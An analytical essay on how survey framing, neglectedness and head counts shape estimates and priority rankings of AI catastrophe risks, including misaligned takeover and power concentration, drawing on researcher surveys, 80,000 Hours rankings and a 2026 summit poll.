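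In one experiment, Colin Camerer and three colleagues had 192 people trade bets on future temperatures, share prices and sports results, so that each bet's price could serve as an estimate of its probability. Some participants could bet separately on two ranges of temperature in the German city of Münster, while others could bet only on the two ranges combined. According to *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, from The Journalist's Resource, the price was 0.354 for 20 to 23.9 °C and 0.496 for 24 °C and above, a total of 0.85. The price of the combined range was 0.707, so splitting it added 14 percentage points to the apparent probability of the same weather. The average increase was 15 points for weather, 23 for sports and 27 for finance.

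Wording can have a similar effect without any list of options. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several earlier experiments with 603 Americans. In one, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a candidate's chance of getting a job. The median answer was 70% when the wording suggested two outcomes (the candidate would or would not get it) and 50% when it suggested ten. But most of the effects were smaller than in the original experiments, and a similar change in wording had no clear effect on estimates about share prices or on choices between a certain payment and a larger, uncertain one.

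Fox and Clemen found that the bias weakens as people learn more about a subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis are prone to it. AI safety researchers know a lot about AI, but no one has observed an AI catastrophe, and the respondents' low confidence ratings suggest they felt they had little knowledge to adjust their estimates with.

Suppose that a respondent's answer is a weighted average of an even split and what they really believe:

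> answer = w × even share + (1 − w) × belief

In a simplified version of the theory, w is the weight on the even split. If a researcher believes that takeover accounts for 30% of AI catastrophes, w is 0.4, and takeover has three of the six options, the researcher answers 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30%, or 38%. If the options are takeover, war, misuse and "other", takeover's even share is 25% and the answer falls to 28%. The researcher's belief is the same in both cases, but takeover gets 10 points more when the survey lists three versions of it that earlier writers described.

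The figure for "other" may contain a further error. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) found that when some causes are removed from a diagram of the possible causes of a breakdown, people don't transfer all of the removed causes' probability to the "all other" branch. If AI researchers behave in the same way, the survey's 20% for "other" is too low. Neglect would then have made unfamiliar dangers seem *less* likely, because nobody had described them well enough for the survey to list them.

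### How much an even split can explain

Most respondents split the probability unevenly. Of the respondents, 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each. Someone who gives three of the six options no more than 10% each has at least 70% left for the other three. The group averages were nearly equal largely because people favoured different scenarios.

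Carlier and colleagues also compare the answers with two extreme cases. The average difference from the mean would have been zero if every respondent had split the probability evenly among the six options, and about 28 percentage points if they had formed six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option. The actual figures were between 9 and 18 points, a third to two-thirds of the way from the first case to the second.

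The disagreement shows that not everyone split the risk evenly, but respondents may still have been pulled partway towards an even split. The researcher in the example who answered 38% instead of 30% would still disagree with colleagues who favoured takeover. Yet a partial pull cannot easily explain the 50% median. In the simplified formula, a person whose belief is below 50% gives an answer below 50% unless w is 1, which would mean that belief plays no part. If belief at least partly guided everyone's answer, the median of 50% would suggest that the typical respondent attributed about half of the danger to takeover.

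The median could still have been 50% because some respondents split the probability evenly among the scenarios. At most 23% could have done so, since the other 77% gave some scenario 5% or less. If all of that 23% split evenly, the median would have stayed at 50% even if nearly two-thirds of the others had given takeover less than 50%. So the median is some evidence of what respondents believed, but their typical belief could have been noticeably lower.

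The survey team also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This probably reduced careless guessing, but it meant that different people contributed to each average. Someone who has spent hours thinking about an AI-related war may well consider it more likely than someone who has never thought about it. The rule could therefore have raised the averages for less popular scenarios, because sceptics who had ignored them did not answer.

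### Attention and estimates within the field

If working on a danger makes it seem much more probable, we should expect AI safety researchers to have given takeover most of the probability. Carlier and colleagues note that most of their community's discussion of existential risk concerned misaligned systems taking control. Even so, the median respondent gave half of the probability to other scenarios. At least a few of the "other" answers described variations on the three takeover scenarios, so takeover's true share was somewhat above half. That is still weak evidence that attention had strongly inflated the estimate for takeover.

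Most respondents (69%) also said they had lowered their probability for superintelligence, the best-known scenario, since their first year in the field. Almost all of the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years. The survey team thought respondents might still find superintelligence as plausible as before but now expect one of these other disasters to happen first. The drop could also come from partition dependence, a bias in which people start by dividing probability evenly among the scenarios they have in mind, so each new scenario reduces the share of the old ones.

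The clearest sign that people's work is linked to their estimates comes from comparing specialists. Alexander reports that people in government and policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, while people in technical work were more worried about failures to solve hard technical problems. He found the graphs hard to read and guessed that the difference was something like 10% against 15%. That would be small for one scenario, but if it applied to each of the three takeover scenarios, one group would put the chance of takeover at 30% and the other at 45%. People's work may have influenced their estimates, or they may have chosen jobs that addressed the dangers they already feared. The survey recorded each person's estimates only once, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

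"Other" received the highest average of any option, but it combined an unlimited number of scenarios, while each of the other options covered only one type. Most of the scenarios in "other" had received almost no study. Its high average does not show that researchers think dangers are more probable because they are neglected. Ten obscure scenarios at 2% each would add up to the 20% median without any of them being likely.

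### Later surveys by cause

Several later studies examine the causes of AI risk in ways that avoid some of these problems but introduce others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which a panel answers in rounds and can reconsider after seeing the group's views. The experts rated the severity of each risk separately and gave a probability that it would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030.

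| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |

The experts gave each risk its own probability, so these figures do not have to add up to 100%, and a lower estimate for a popular risk does not automatically raise the estimate for a neglected one. The study also gives separate results for business as usual and for a future with pragmatic mitigations, so readers can see how much the experts expected those mitigations to help.

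However, the figures cannot be turned into shares of the risk. The entry for dangerous capabilities covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures, so it mixes misuse with takeover. Competition between developers is a cause of unsafe systems, so the same disaster could count under both competition and dangerous capabilities. Power centralization here includes growing social inequality, which is much broader and often milder than a small group gaining unchecked power over everyone. The intervals also overlap so much that the order of the three risks is uncertain.

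Asking about each risk separately doesn't remove the pull towards an even split either. The experts distributed probability over severity levels from 1 to 5, and an even split would put 20% on the worst. All three probabilities are within four percentage points of that. This may be a coincidence, and the mean severities were about 3.5, whereas an even split would give 3. But similar probabilities for very different risks are a reason for caution.

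*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed language models instead of people about AI risk. The models estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, then chose the most likely primary cause from malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. Only one of the four options covers takeover, so random answers would give it 25%, half of what they would give it on the 2021 list.

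Choosing a single cause also loses most of the information in a conditional share. If every model gave rogue AI a 40% share and each alternative 20%, they would all choose rogue AI, and counting their answers would put its share at 100%. The models' choices also aren't independent evidence about the danger, because the models were trained on human writing, in which some scenarios are far more prominent than others.

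Open questions give respondents no list of options to split their answers evenly over. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. But people may worry most about a danger because it is likely, because it would be terrible or because nobody is dealing with it, so their answers cannot be converted into probabilities. The team valued the answers as a record of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

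A future survey could measure partition dependence directly by randomly giving respondents different lists. Half could see takeover as one option out of four, and the other half as three out of six. The average total for takeover would differ between the groups by 25 points if everyone split evenly, by 10 points under the simplified formula with a weight of 0.4, and by zero if the lists had no influence. To learn anything about priorities, the researchers would also have to ask how much each risk would fall if more people worked on it.

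## Priority rankings from 80,000 Hours and a 2026 summit

80,000 Hours publishes a list of the world's most pressing problems for people choosing a career. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (January 2026) reprinted it, with power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Power-seeking AI is 80,000 Hours' name for the systems behind a misaligned takeover. The list continues with a group of emerging challenges, including the use of AI by malicious people to create new weapons, and then great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. 80,000 Hours' career guide chapter *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes the top three as "nearly tied".

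### What a place on the list means

80,000 Hours says it wants to find the problems where an additional person can do the most good, given how society already divides its effort. It compares problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability, whose product is marginal value. It adds that if working on its top problems were common sense, those problems would already get more attention and it would have to rank them lower. A danger can therefore fall in the ranking even if its likelihood hasn't changed.

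The list and its FAQ don't explicitly warn that a higher rank doesn't mean a more likely catastrophe, but a careful reader can work this out from the lower entries. Factory farming is already happening, and about 10 million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are cheap to prevent or manage. These harms are certain, yet they rank below an AI takeover that may never happen. The order also depends on values. 80,000 Hours names its concern for all future generations as one of the most important and controversial reasons for its ranking, and a reader who doesn't share that concern could reorder the list without changing any of the probabilities.

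In its case for working on pandemics, 80,000 Hours treats likelihood and priority separately. It thinks a pandemic that kills over 100 million people in the next century is about as likely as a large-scale nuclear war or more than 6°C of warming. It ranks pandemics higher because an engineered disease could kill over 90% of people, and because pandemic prevention receives much less money than climate change. The guide cites forecasts from the website Metaculus for a 10% fall in the world's population by 2100. These put the chance at 13.7% for a pandemic or bioweapon, 10.8% for nuclear war and 2.2% for climate change, so they support the comparison with nuclear war much better than the one with climate change.

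The ranking comes from judgement, and nobody can derive a probability from it. Arden Koehler, the website director at the time, explained the process in a forum discussion, *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Staff and outside advisers gave their personal rankings in surveys. Koehler started from the previous list and combined the responses without a vote or a formula. 80,000 Hours used to publish numerical scores. On its 2016 scores, AI was over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Koehler said the organisation dropped the scores because they looked more precise than they were and its views had not really been based on the calculations.

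Small Wars Journal kept the statement that these problems most need more people, but introduced them as "emerging world crises". Someone skimming the numbers under that description could easily mistake them for a ranking of what is most likely to go wrong.

### Probability in the AI profiles

Behind each entry on the list is a longer article, or profile. The profile on takeover, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, divides its argument into five claims:

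1. Humans will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
2. Such systems may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity.
3. They could succeed.
4. People might build them without enough safeguards, despite the risks.
5. Work on the problem is tractable and neglected.

Claims 1 to 4 are about whether a takeover will happen, and claim 5 is about the value of trying to prevent it. A reader could accept claims 1 to 4, reject claim 5, and work on something else while expecting a takeover. Neglect may be relevant to claim 4, since a world with few safety researchers may well have worse safeguards, but that requires a separate argument about what additional researchers would have achieved.

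The profile also considers objections to working on takeover, including that developers might solve the problem anyway while making AI useful, and that it might be extremely difficult to solve. Both would mean that an extra researcher achieves less, but the first would make takeover less likely and the second would make it more likely. An argument against working on a danger may therefore be a reason to think the danger is greater.

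Hadshar's (2025) profile, *Extreme power concentration*, considers the same two objections, that power might stay distributed by default and that the forces concentrating it might be too strong to stop. Hadshar defines extreme power concentration as a small group making all the important decisions about the future, and gives no figure for its probability, calling it "high enough to be very concerning" but far from guaranteed. Some of the mechanisms, such as AI replacing human workers, seem "decently likely", but they are only steps towards that outcome. Even a successful coup against a powerful government might fall far short of it, so an estimate for coups would be a poor estimate for extreme power concentration.

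Hadshar says the problem is so neglected that it is hard to tell how tractable it is. Some work could also backfire. Stronger government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power while making it easier for officials to do so, and publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power. Although 80,000 Hours ranks the problem as the second most pressing, Hadshar advises most people, for now, to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. Hadshar adds that those who are well placed to help may find it their best option.

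In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added power concentration near the top of its problem list. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* said that 80,000 Hours was not sure how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs could be, but that because so few people worked on them, it might be even more important for people to consider working on power grabs than on takeover. This argument bases the priority on neglect without estimating the probability, which is sound as long as the probability isn't tiny.

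The career guide gives several estimates of AI risk, all in its section on losing control of AI. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at over 5%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for helping found modern AI, has put the chance of extinction due to AI within 30 years at 10–20%. The guide's author thinks 5% is too low. As the guide words them, these estimates cover bad outcomes from AI in general, and some of that risk could come from misuse or war. The section on power concentration gives no estimate, so a reader might attribute the whole 25% to AI takeover.

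80,000 Hours used to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, putting it at between 1% and 10% in 2017. Rob Bensinger complained that such a cautious range hid what specialists believed. His 2021 survey partly supports that complaint, since a small majority of respondents from the organisations he had in mind gave answers above 10% to the research question.

A careers adviser may need only the bottom of the range, because a 1% risk could be enough to justify recommending a neglected field. But 1% would be a misleading forecast if the adviser and most specialists thought the risk was above 10%.

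### MacAskill's case for governing explosive growth

William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar argument in early 2024 for a broader set of problems. He thought AI might soon compress centuries of technological progress into months or years, and compared this to medieval Europe going through a thousand years of intellectual and technological change in a few years. Even if researchers made enough progress on alignment, he argued, humanity would face hard-to-reverse decisions, such as who controls an automated army, what rights digital beings should have and who gets the resources of space.

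He judged the governance of this period to be about as important as alignment, "not dramatically less tractable" and much more neglected. He concluded that extra work on it seemed to do more good than extra work on alignment. In terms of the three factors, the claim is

> governance's advantage = importance ratio × tractability ratio × neglectedness ratio

where each ratio is the figure for governance divided by the figure for alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two problems are equally important, that governance is half as tractable, and that 20 times fewer people work on it. The advantage is 1 × 0.5 × 20, or 10.

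Now suppose that a disastrous failure of governance is only half as likely as a takeover, and equally bad. The importance ratio falls to 0.5 and the advantage to 5, so the next person should still choose governance. The advantage would disappear only if the failure were a tenth as likely as a takeover. MacAskill's conclusion can therefore hold even if governance failure is the less likely danger. But the probability of that failure multiplied by its badness must still be reasonably large, and having few people work on the problem doesn't make it so.

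Tractability is the weakest part of the argument. MacAskill acknowledged that it was hard to know what mattered most in this area, what changes would be desirable or even what good research would look like, so it is difficult to be confident that governance is nearly as tractable as alignment. If governance were only a twentieth as tractable, its advantage in the example would disappear even if the two were equally important.

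The category's breadth also makes it hard to count the people working on it. MacAskill added together many decisions to get a category comparable in importance to alignment, so a fair count should include everyone working on any of them, even specialists in arms control and space law who may never mention AI. But many of these specialists may be doing work that wouldn't help during explosive growth.

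Success in alignment could also make a governance failure more likely. Suppose that humanity mishandles these decisions in 25% of the futures where alignment works, and never gets to make them in the futures where alignment fails, because AI takes over. If alignment has a 60% chance of working, the probability of a governance failure is 15%. If better research raises that chance to 90%, the probability of a governance failure rises to 22.5%, because more futures reach the point where governance matters. The probability would rise even if the number of people working on governance stayed the same.

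### The summit poll

MacAskill later reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. The 16 respondents ranked nine areas by priority, imagining that they were allocating "a highly capable person who could productively work on any area".

| Place | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Risks from misaligned power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tied) | AI's impact on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
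| 3 (tied) | Governance after the arrival of human-level general AI |
| 5 | Biological risk |
| 6 | AI character |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade |
| 9 | Space governance |

The question was where one more person should go. A respondent could think takeover is several times as likely as power concentration and still send the extra person to power concentration because that field is so small. Some of the areas can't be ranked by likelihood because they don't have a probability in any ordinary sense. AI character concerns how AI systems should behave, and acausal trade is a theory about cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices.

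The rest of the survey and MacAskill's comments on it are also about priority. In another item, respondents judged whether other AI issues, taken together, were comparable to takeover or biological risk in importance × tractability × neglectedness. MacAskill estimated that people in effective altruism and AI safety devoted 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to extreme power concentration. He thought growing interest in power concentration was partly a correction of this imbalance.

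The result may not apply to ordinary recruits. An exceptionally capable person who can work on anything might found a research group in an almost empty field. Someone who needs supervision and an existing job might do more good in alignment. This fits Hadshar's advice that most people should not yet work directly on power concentration.

MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He combined the answers into Borda scores, which give the most points for first place and one fewer for each place below it. An option can win this way without being most people's first choice. Suppose 9 of the 16 respondents had ranked takeover first and power concentration second, while the other 7 had ranked power concentration first and takeover fourth. With eight points for first place, power concentration would win by 119 points to 107, although a majority had ranked takeover first.

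The respondents may also have disagreed about how bad each outcome would be. MacAskill reported the poll under a forum post whose writer was unsure that power concentration deserved as much priority as takeover. The writer argued that human extinction is clearly permanent, while the effects of most other actions fade over time, and that misaligned AI seemed more likely than human rulers to cause extinction. MacAskill replied that humanity would probably survive being disempowered by AI, perhaps with a probability of 80% or more. If he is right, the difference in how bad the two outcomes are is smaller than the writer supposed, but that doesn't show which is more likely.

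### How neglect could inflate either estimate

The post's writer was inclined to give risks other than extinction more priority than before, but worried that this was partly for bad reasons, such as deferring to the general mood without fully understanding the arguments behind it. That worry was about priorities, but estimates of probability could drift in the same way. If respected researchers move into a field because few people work in it, their colleagues may assume they found it to be more dangerous.

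Even if nobody is biased towards neglected problems, an estimate can also be too high because people go looking for such problems. The career guide asks whether there are "even weirder, more niche issues" that are as promising now as AI safety was in 2015. Few people have checked the arguments for such issues, so estimates of how probable they are are likely to contain large errors. Suppose that ten neglected dangers each have a true probability of 5%, and that analysts put half of them at 2.5% and half at 10%. Anyone who picks the danger with the highest estimate will pick one that the analysts have overestimated.

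80,000 Hours recognises this kind of error. It says one reason to doubt very large differences between problems is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme estimates to look less extreme on further study. It also said in *Updates to our list* that power grabs might turn out less pressing as more people studied them.

In 2015, AI takeover was an obscure danger, and claims about it had few critics. Those claims have had far more scrutiny since then, which should have removed some errors, although people who join a field because they fear a disaster may not be its harshest critics. Power concentration is now closer to where takeover was in 2015, so anyone who suspects that neglect once inflated estimates of takeover has the same reason to doubt new estimates of power concentration. One commenter on Hadshar's profile, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, thought the risk from power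 concentration seemed equal to or greater than that from takeover, and hoped that ten times as many people would be usefully working on it by 2027. The comment gives no probability, and "greater" could mean more likely, worse or both.

### Is technical alignment still neglected?

80,000 Hours' career guide says about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. It bases this on a September 2025 analysis by Stephen McAleese, who estimated 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers and 500 non-technical ones. Safety is broader than alignment, so the number doing technical alignment research is probably below 600.

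| Danger | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | About 1,000 | Up to about $1 billion a year |
| Power concentration | A few dozen, fewer of them full-time | One public programme of $4 million, plus private funding |
| Engineered pandemics | Not given | $1–2 billion a year, or up to $10 billion on a broader count |

The figures for power concentration are particularly rough. They are informal estimates by people who know the field, and nobody appears to have conducted a census. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on the problem at a handful of organisations, and of only one public round of grants as of September 2025. The career guide gives "tens" of people, but its footnote for that number cites a book on economic history. 80,000 Hours' FAQ gives only "a handful".

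Work on misuse is harder to count because it spans several fields. For example, a person who stockpiles protective equipment reduces the harm from an AI-designed disease without working on AI. The nearest figures are for engineered pandemics, and they vary with the definition. The career guide puts worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks at about $130 billion in 2024. It cites an expert's estimate of $1–10 billion for spending relevant to the worst pandemics, and says that probably less than $100 million goes to the most effective work. An analyst could make the field look more than a thousand times as neglected by moving from the broadest definition to the narrowest.

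The same thing can happen with power concentration. Hadshar notes that many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work to prevent concentrations of power in general. If an analyst counts constitutional lawyers and anti-corruption officials, the field is large. The few dozen are only the people who focus on extreme concentration driven by AI.

Technical alignment is still neglected compared with most major problems. The career guide says millions of people work on climate change or global health, and companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year to make AI more powerful. It also estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers are developing the most advanced AI, so there could be up to ten of them for every person working on alignment and control.

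But alignment is less neglected than power concentration. If "a few dozen" means 30, about 33 times as many people work on alignment. The difference in funding may be larger, since $1 billion is 250 times $4 million, but 80,000 Hours calls the $1 billion an upper estimate, and the $4 million excludes private grants. Multiplying people by money and taking the square root, as one reply to Cooper's essay suggested, gives a ratio of about 90, near the top of MacAskill's range of 10 to 100.

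If returns are logarithmic, it is best to divide people between problems in proportion to importance multiplied by tractability, as a forum commenter argued when asked whether AI safety was still neglected. Suppose takeover accounts for 60% of the expected harm from the two dangers and power concentration for 40%, and both are equally tractable. The best division of 1,030 people would then put about 410 on power concentration instead of 30. Alignment would have too many people relative to power concentration, even if both fields had far too few relative to the rest of the world's problems.

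These counts also make the near tie in 80,000 Hours' ranking a poor guide to probability. If returns were logarithmic and the two dangers were equally bad and equally tractable, they would tie only if takeover were 33 times as probable as power concentration. A 15% probability of takeover would then imply a probability of less than 0.5% for power concentration. That inference would be unsafe because 80,000 Hours may think power concentration is less tractable, or that work on it is more likely to suffer from badly chosen projects.

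The head counts may still be enough to choose between the fields when the probability is very uncertain. Suppose that takeover has a 15% probability, that power concentration could have any probability from 1% to 20%, and that the two are equally bad and equally tractable. With logarithmic returns, an extra person does between 2 and 44 times as much good working on power concentration as on takeover, so power concentration is the better choice throughout that range. If progress instead grows with the square root of effort, as it may in a young field, the multiple is between about 0.4 and 8, so the better choice depends on the probability.

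### When the counts change

When a field grows, the value of another recruit falls much faster than the risk does. Suppose power concentration has a 10% probability and the same tractability as in the earlier examples, and the field unexpectedly doubles from 30 people to 60. The value of one more person immediately falls by about half.

The probability falls only as far as the recruits' work can be expected to succeed. A forecaster who expects them to be as effective as the formula assumes should lower the estimate from 10% to about 9.3%. One who expects them to achieve nothing should leave it at 10%, and one who fears they will give ambitious officials ideas should raise it.

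Alignment may have gone through a larger change of this kind. The commenter who discussed the best division of people estimated that fewer than 200 people were then thinking about AI safety full-time, while McAleese's later figure was about 1,100. The definitions may differ, but if the field grew from 200 to 1,100 and the same formula applied, the value of one more person would have fallen by about 85%, while the risk of takeover would have fallen by only about 16%, for example from 17.8% to 15%. Someone who put the chance of takeover at roughly one in six in both periods could consistently have recommended alignment to every newcomer in the earlier period and power concentration in the later one.

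Head counts now also leave out the work of AI agents, which have begun to do alignment research, the subject of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026). If such agents did as much useful work as another 1,000 people, one more human would increase the total effort by 0.05% instead of 0.1%, and alignment would receive about 67 times as much effort as power concentration instead of 33 times. A person who directs the agents well might still contribute more than before, if a lack of good direction is what limits the research. The agents' work would reduce the risk of takeover only if their solutions also worked on the more powerful systems capable of taking over.
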